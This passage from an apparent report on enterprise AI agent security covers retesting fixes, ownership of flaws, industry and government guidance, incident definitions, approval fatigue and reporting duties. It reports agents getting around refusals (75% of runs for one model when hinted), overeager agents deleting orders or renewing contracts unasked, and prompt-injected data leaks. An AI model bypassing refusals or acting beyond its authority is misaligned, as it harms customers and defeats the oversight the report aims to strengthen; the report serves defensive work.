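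3. Try every other known route to the same effect, including other tools, credentials and stored passwords.
4. Confirm that the agent can still do its legitimate work.
5. Repeat the tests on every affected machine.

A single refusal shows that the database blocks that command for that account. Repeating the test adds little, since any remaining risk lies mainly in untested routes.

The third step matters because permissions overlap. An agent that loses permission to read one file may still have access to the whole folder. *Aletheia* (2026), a program that looks for unnecessary permissions in coding agents' settings, therefore compares what the agent can access before and after a change to check whether removing the permission had any effect.

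A test of a check in the harness has to send its call through the harness, because some products have displayed approval rules that they never applied. The database may also accept the same command from a program that bypasses the harness, so the company should test that route separately.

Salomon and colleagues suggest different tests for other kinds of flaw. For an unreviewed plugin, the company should confirm that the plugin can no longer run. For a temporary credential, it should check that the credential stops working when it expires. If the flaw was a lack of evidence about which agent acted, the company can perform a harmless action through each route and check whether the logs show which agent was responsible. A lack of new alerts isn't enough to prove any of these flaws closed, because the agent may just have had different tasks.

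### When to reopen a record

Proof of closure applies to the setup that the company tested. The record should therefore list what the proof depends on, so that a relevant change triggers a new test. The following rules are inferences from the studies above, and nobody has shown that they are the best ones:

| Change | Why the old proof may no longer apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The new model may behave differently in the same situation | Sample runs for each kind of task |
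| New tool, connector or skill | It may offer another route to the same effect | Every new route, with direct calls |
| New permission, credential or saved approval | It may restore access that the fix removed | The harmful call, using the new access |
| Harness update | The new version may apply rules differently | A forbidden call through the harness |
| New kind of task | The earlier runs didn't cover it | Sample runs for that task |

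A newer model isn't necessarily safer. When a refusal came with a hint, GPT-6 Luna got around the refusal in 75% of Lian and colleagues' runs, compared with 46% for the older GPT-5.6 Luna.

The company could mark a closed record as "needs retest" after any of these changes, then reopen the record if the test fails or nobody completes the test by a set date. If a new permission clearly restores the harmful access, the company should reopen the record at once.

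The fix determines how much retesting a change requires. If the company relied on a prompt instruction, a new model could mean another 299 runs for each kind of task. If it relied on a read-only database account, the new model has the same restrictions as the old one, and a few direct calls can confirm that the account hasn't changed.

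## How an organisation runs a security programme for agents

Retesting after every new model or connector happens only if someone is responsible for it. Assigning that responsibility is hard with agents because one person uses the agent, another department pays for it, and other teams control its credentials and the systems behind it. Industry groups and governments published a good deal of guidance on agent security in 2026, but most of it covers the controls a company should have in more detail than how to manage the flaws those controls miss.

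### Who owns the inventory

*Agent Baseline* (Familusi, Manning and colleagues) proposes that each business department register and own its agents. The security team writes the rules on which agents need registering and what the record must contain. It can't register and own every agent itself because agents change too easily. In many products, a user can add a skill just by copying a text file into a certain folder, and the same file in another folder would be ordinary documentation.

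Each registered agent has a business owner and a technical owner. Any exception to the rules needs its own owner and an expiry date. Agents below a stated level of risk can stay unregistered, and the company accepts that risk. An unregistered agent above that level counts as a finding.

To encourage registration, the company gives credentials and approved connections only to registered agents. This works only if agents can't get credentials another way. The three developers in the DROP TABLE case already had production credentials in their development environments, so they would have gained nothing by registering their agents. The company therefore has to remove such credentials first.

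### How findings arrive

Most companies already have tools that can each detect part of an agent's posture. Salomon and colleagues list several of them, and the retailer's record A, about coding agents that can use a production password without approval, shows what each would contribute:

| Source | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Secret scanner | A production password in a script |
| Laptop monitor | The command that deleted the orders |
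| Database monitor | The 300 deleted orders |
| Identity system | An account with administrator's rights |
| Agent platform | Approvals turned off |

No single source shows the whole flaw, so someone has to combine them. Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026) similarly states, without giving data, that most teams already run three or four of the controls it describes but haven't connected them.

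Other findings come from red-team tests, in which staff or contractors attack the company's own agents, and from users and outside researchers. Familusi and colleagues recommend logging refused network connections too, because these can be an early sign that someone has planted instructions in the agent's input.

The published guidance doesn't specify who should open and close a record for a lasting flaw. An organisation could let anyone report a problem and have a security analyst open the record after confirming that the agent can cause the reported effect. The agent's business owner would then decide whether to fix the flaw or accept the risk, since the owner's department benefits from the agent and would bear much of any loss. Someone who didn't work on the fix should test it and close the record.

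### One finding, three teams

In the DROP TABLE case, Salomon and colleagues' record names separate owners for the agent platform, identities and database controls. An invented timetable for the retailer's record A illustrates why all three may be needed:

1. **Day 1.** A scanner finds the production password in a script. An analyst discovers that approvals are off, opens the record, and finds the same setup on 14 laptops. The head of engineering becomes the record's owner.
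2. **Day 4.** The database team creates an account that can read sales figures but can't read customer details or change anything.
3. **Day 9.** The identity team sets up a way for developers to get extra rights for an hour at a time. It is about to cancel the old password when the database team notices that the nightly sales report uses it too. The report needs its own account first.
4. **Day 12.** The identity team cancels the old password.
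5. **Day 15.** The platform team installs settings that require approval for every production change and that developers can't override.
6. **Day 16.** An analyst retests all 14 laptops, and two fail. They belong to contractors, and the platform team doesn't manage them. An agent on either laptop could still use an hour of extra rights without approval.
7. **Day 20.** The identity team stops issuing extra rights to laptops the company doesn't manage. The retest passes, and the analyst closes the record.

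If each team had worked from its own ticket, all three tickets would have been closed by day 15 with the flaw still present on two laptops. Cancelling the password on day 1 would have protected the database sooner but broken the sales report, and the owner of the record should make that choice. If agents were actively deleting orders, protecting the database would matter more than keeping the report working.

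### Responsibility between companies

Some fixes are outside the deployer's control. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) divides responsibility according to who runs the agent and its harness:

| Task | The company runs the agent | A provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operate the model | Model provider | Model provider |
| Secure and isolate the place where the agent runs | Company | Mostly the provider |
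| Protect stored credentials | Company | Provider, if its platform stores them |
| Decide which data and systems the agent may reach | Company | Company |
| Decide when an action needs approval | Company | Company |

A single task can involve both arrangements. If a provider's agent reaches the retailer's database through a connector on the retailer's own server, the retailer is still responsible for that connector.

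OpenAI also states that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This position serves OpenAI's interests as a seller of agents, but it is also realistic because only the deployer knows what its databases contain. The deployer can't inspect everything, so OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence a provider can supply about the controls it runs. It doesn't commit providers to supplying any. It would be better for a customer to have the contract specify what evidence the provider must supply, how long it keeps logs and how quickly it reports changes.

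Harness makers and connector authors get less attention. The Frontier Model Forum describes what model developers, deployers and users can each do to make agents safer. It defines tool and harness providers in the same list but gives them no tasks, although many of the flaws in OpenClaw and similar products arose in the harness.

OpenAI's answer is to give each connector an owner inside the company. If an update adds a delete function to a connector for reading support tickets, the owner should keep that function blocked until someone has reviewed it. Otherwise, the agent's effective authority would grow without anyone at the company deciding that it should, even though the connector's author may have done nothing wrong.

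### What the guidance requires and leaves open

None of the guidance below is binding on a company that deploys agents.

| Guidance | Who wrote it | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Baseline*, by Familusi and colleagues | Staff of Docker, Snyk and Keycard | 35 controls, with evidence that they work | Time limits and acceptable failure rates |
| OpenAI's guide | A provider of models and agents | A seven-point checklist, from an inventory to plans for stopping an agent | What evidence providers owe their customers |
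| Frontier Model Forum brief | An industry body of AI companies | Controls on the model, harness, tools and surrounding system | Duties of tool and harness makers |
| NIST's identity project | The US standards agency | Nothing yet | Most of its content, including what form it will take |

*Agent Baseline* is the most specific. Its 35 controls fall under six outcomes: discover (7), constrain (4), authorise (9), observe (6), validate (4) and respond (5). One control requires the company to map each agent to every identity it can use and every action those identities permit. Another requires the company to block a component whose code, instructions or permissions have changed without approval.

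The controls often leave companies to set the difficult numbers themselves. One requires a company to be able to revoke an agent's access within a period "appropriate to the potential impact", which a company could claim to meet whether it takes a minute or a week. The draft also comes from vendors with an interest in the result, and Docker's announcement promotes its own products for isolating and governing agents. It is a good sign that Docker invited comments until 30 September 2026 and asked specifically for evidence that a control doesn't work or takes too much effort, but the draft reports no trial of the controls.

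NIST has moved more slowly. In February 2026, its applied cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked how companies might identify agents and which existing standards could apply. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The centre's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and leaves open whether to build a demonstration or produce something else. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term US agencies now use where others say AI.) *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that the project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. The project would therefore help the retailer manage its own agents but not those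 that customers send to its website.

National cybersecurity agencies are more cautious than the vendors. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly issued the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In a summary, ASD's ACSC (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. *Agent Baseline*, by contrast, aims to help companies give agents more autonomy as their controls improve.

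The two also differ on approvals. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions. *Agent Baseline* would allow approval by either a person or a fixed rule that the agent can't influence. A fixed rule is more consistent when the company can state in advance what is allowed, such as refunds up to the price of the order, but a person is more useful when the decision depends on something nobody wrote down.

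### When a finding is also an incident

A company needs to decide what counts as an incident before one happens, and existing definitions differ. OpenAI includes any failure or misuse that causes, or could plausibly cause, an unauthorised effect. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses a narrower term, "control incident", for significant actions that break the operator's rules or safeguards and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but the agencies say the practices may also suit deployers.

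An overeager agent that deletes real customers' orders would probably meet both definitions. An agent that leaks data because of a prompt injection would meet only OpenAI's, since an attacker directed it. The two DROP TABLE commands are harder to classify. They don't fit the agencies' definition because they did what the developers wanted, but they might fit OpenAI's if "failure" includes a missing check. A company that uses the broader definition will record more near misses, but it may also start a formal response to setups that only need a repair.

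To stop an agent, responders have to both end its process and revoke its tokens. OpenAI notes that a token the agent has already received may keep working elsewhere, and that revoking the token may not stop work in progress. Familusi and colleagues add that the harmful part may be a skill or connector that many agents share. Removing one copy of a malicious skill leaves the others in place, so the company has to block it everywhere and prevent anyone from reinstalling it.

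*Agent Baseline* also recommends milder responses before stopping an agent completely, beginning with a refusal that explains the reason and the approved way to proceed, such as asking for temporary access. This advice needs care because, in Lian and colleagues' tests, agents got around refusals less often once the harness removed troubleshooting hints. Those hints pointed to another tool rather than a formal request for permission, so the results don't directly contradict the advice. But they do suggest that a company should test the wording of its refusals and block every route to the same effect.

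### Approval fatigue

When an agent frequently asks for approval, its user may start clicking "allow" without reading, just to keep the work moving. NIST's *Back to the Future* compares this to an attack on login systems in which an intruder sends repeated requests to someone's phone until they accept one.

This is an analogy, and NIST gives no measurements for agents. The direct evidence is limited. The high approval rate that Chen and Lin cite may mostly reflect harmless requests. The three developers in the DROP TABLE case turned approvals off altogether. Familusi and colleagues describe users who remove the limits one "always allow" at a time. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether approvals that people click through create only an illusion of oversight.

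The missing figure is the share of harmful requests that people refuse. A company could measure it by occasionally planting a request that looks dangerous but can't cause harm, as with fake phishing emails sent to staff. If developers refused 12 of 20 planted requests, the estimate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 36% to 81%. The company should also count how often people refuse legitimate requests, because otherwise someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

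The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Agent Baseline* proposes letting an agent run commands freely inside an isolated environment and checking what leaves it, such as a code change or a message. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", which let the user agree to a set of actions in advance, but these help only if the harness enforces them.

The remaining approval requests should depend on an action's effect. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may be within its limits, so a spending limit alone would allow the renewal. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious effect an agent can complete before it reaches another independent decision, which is a good way to find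 where an approval is worth the interruption.

### Reporting to and from outsiders

An outside researcher who finds a flaw in an agent may have nowhere suitable to send it. AI companies' bug bounties, which pay for reports of flaws, cover the companies' own products. In October 2025, Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws. It offered payment for "rogue actions", in which an attack makes a product alter a victim's account or data, and for leaks of sensitive data, but it excluded jailbreaks.

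Such programmes are of little use for a flaw in one customer's setup. If a stranger can get the retailer's support agent to reveal someone else's orders, the retailer needs to receive the report. In its disclosure policy, the retailer should state whether researchers may send test instructions to its agents and which accounts they may use. Because agents behave unpredictably, it should also ask researchers how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

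Legal duties to report depend on who made the product and what went wrong. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements on the EU market. As adopted in 2024, it set 11 September 2026 as the start of their reporting duties, while most of its other requirements begin in December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must:

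- send an early warning within 24 hours
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours
- send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available

The duty includes products that were already on the market, and manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security.

The act treats a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. A faulty check that an overeager agent gets past during a harmless task would not meet that test. The retailer doesn't sell its coding agent, so the act would not require it to report its own unsafe settings. The act could require the commercial makers of the agent's harness and connectors to report flaws in those products.

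Data protection law applies more directly to deployers and covers incidents that involve no attacker. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, a personal data breach includes accidental loss or disclosure. The organisation responsible for the data has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The support agent's disclosure of one customer's order history to another could therefore require a report. In both regimes the deadline starts when the organisation learns of the problem, so the people who handle agent alerts need to know when to call the legal team.

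### Measures, and how to game them

Salomon and colleagues suggest four measures for a programme that tracks lasting flaws. A team can improve any of them without making its agents safer:

| Measure | How a team could game it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records with an owner | Name one security manager as the owner of everything | Ask whether the owner can change the system or accept the risk |
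| Median exposure time | Count from the first alert, or leave out open records | Count from when the conditions first existed together, and include open records |
| Recurrence | Open a new record when an old flaw returns, or stop looking for it | Match new records against closed ones, and report how many machines someone inspected |
| Verified closures | Split one flaw into a record for each laptop, or fix only the easy ones | Have someone else repeat a sample of the tests, and report what remains open |

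The median exposure time can be much too low if it leaves out open records. Suppose a company has closed five records after exposures of 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14 days, which gives a median of 9 days. Six more records are still open after 60, 75, 90, 120, 150 and 200 days. With all 11 included, the median is the sixth value, which will be at least 60 days. The company can't calculate it exactly yet because those six flaws are still exposed.

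The size of the backlog provides another check. If the number of open records is roughly stable, a standard result from queueing theory called Little's law gives:

average number open = new records per month × average months open

A team that opens 10 records a month and usually has 50 open must be taking about five months on average to close each one. If it reports an average of one month, it is probably leaving out the old records. The five months are counted from when the team opens a record, so the full exposure is longer.

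Any of these measures can also get worse because the programme is improving. A new scanner may find flaws that have existed for a year, which raises both the backlog and the median exposure. Managers who punish a team for these increases give it a reason to stop scanning.

### Does a lasting record work better than handling alerts?

Salomon and colleagues predict that a team using APV records will do better on all four measures than one that only handles alerts. They call this hypothesis "event-model mismatch" because alerts describe single events while the flaw persists between them. They present it as untested, and the guidance from Docker, OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and NIST doesn't include results from any organisation that has made the comparison.

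There are good reasons to expect some benefit from keeping a record. In the retailer's timetable, the record still listed two failed laptops after all three teams had finished their own work. But a record doesn't give anyone more time to fix flaws, so if the database team is already months behind, better records may only make its list of unfixed flaws more accurate.

Two of the measures also favour the APV record because it has fields for an owner and for proof of closure. A company that only handles alerts may never write either down, so it could remove a dangerous password and get no credit. A fair comparison would need auditors to inspect both groups' agents on the same dates, without relying on either group's paperwork, and count the dangerous setups and how long each had lasted.

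The groups should have the same scanners and the same number of staff. Otherwise, the effects of extra attention might be mistaken for effects of the record. A third group should use strict configuration rules, because many companies could adopt those without a new kind of record.

If 30% of flaws came back under alert-only handling and 15% with lasting records, such a study would need about 120 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if flaws within the same team tended to recur together, which seems likely when colleagues copy each other's settings. Few companies will have that many confirmed flaws, so several would probably have to pool their results and agree beforehand on what counts as one flaw.
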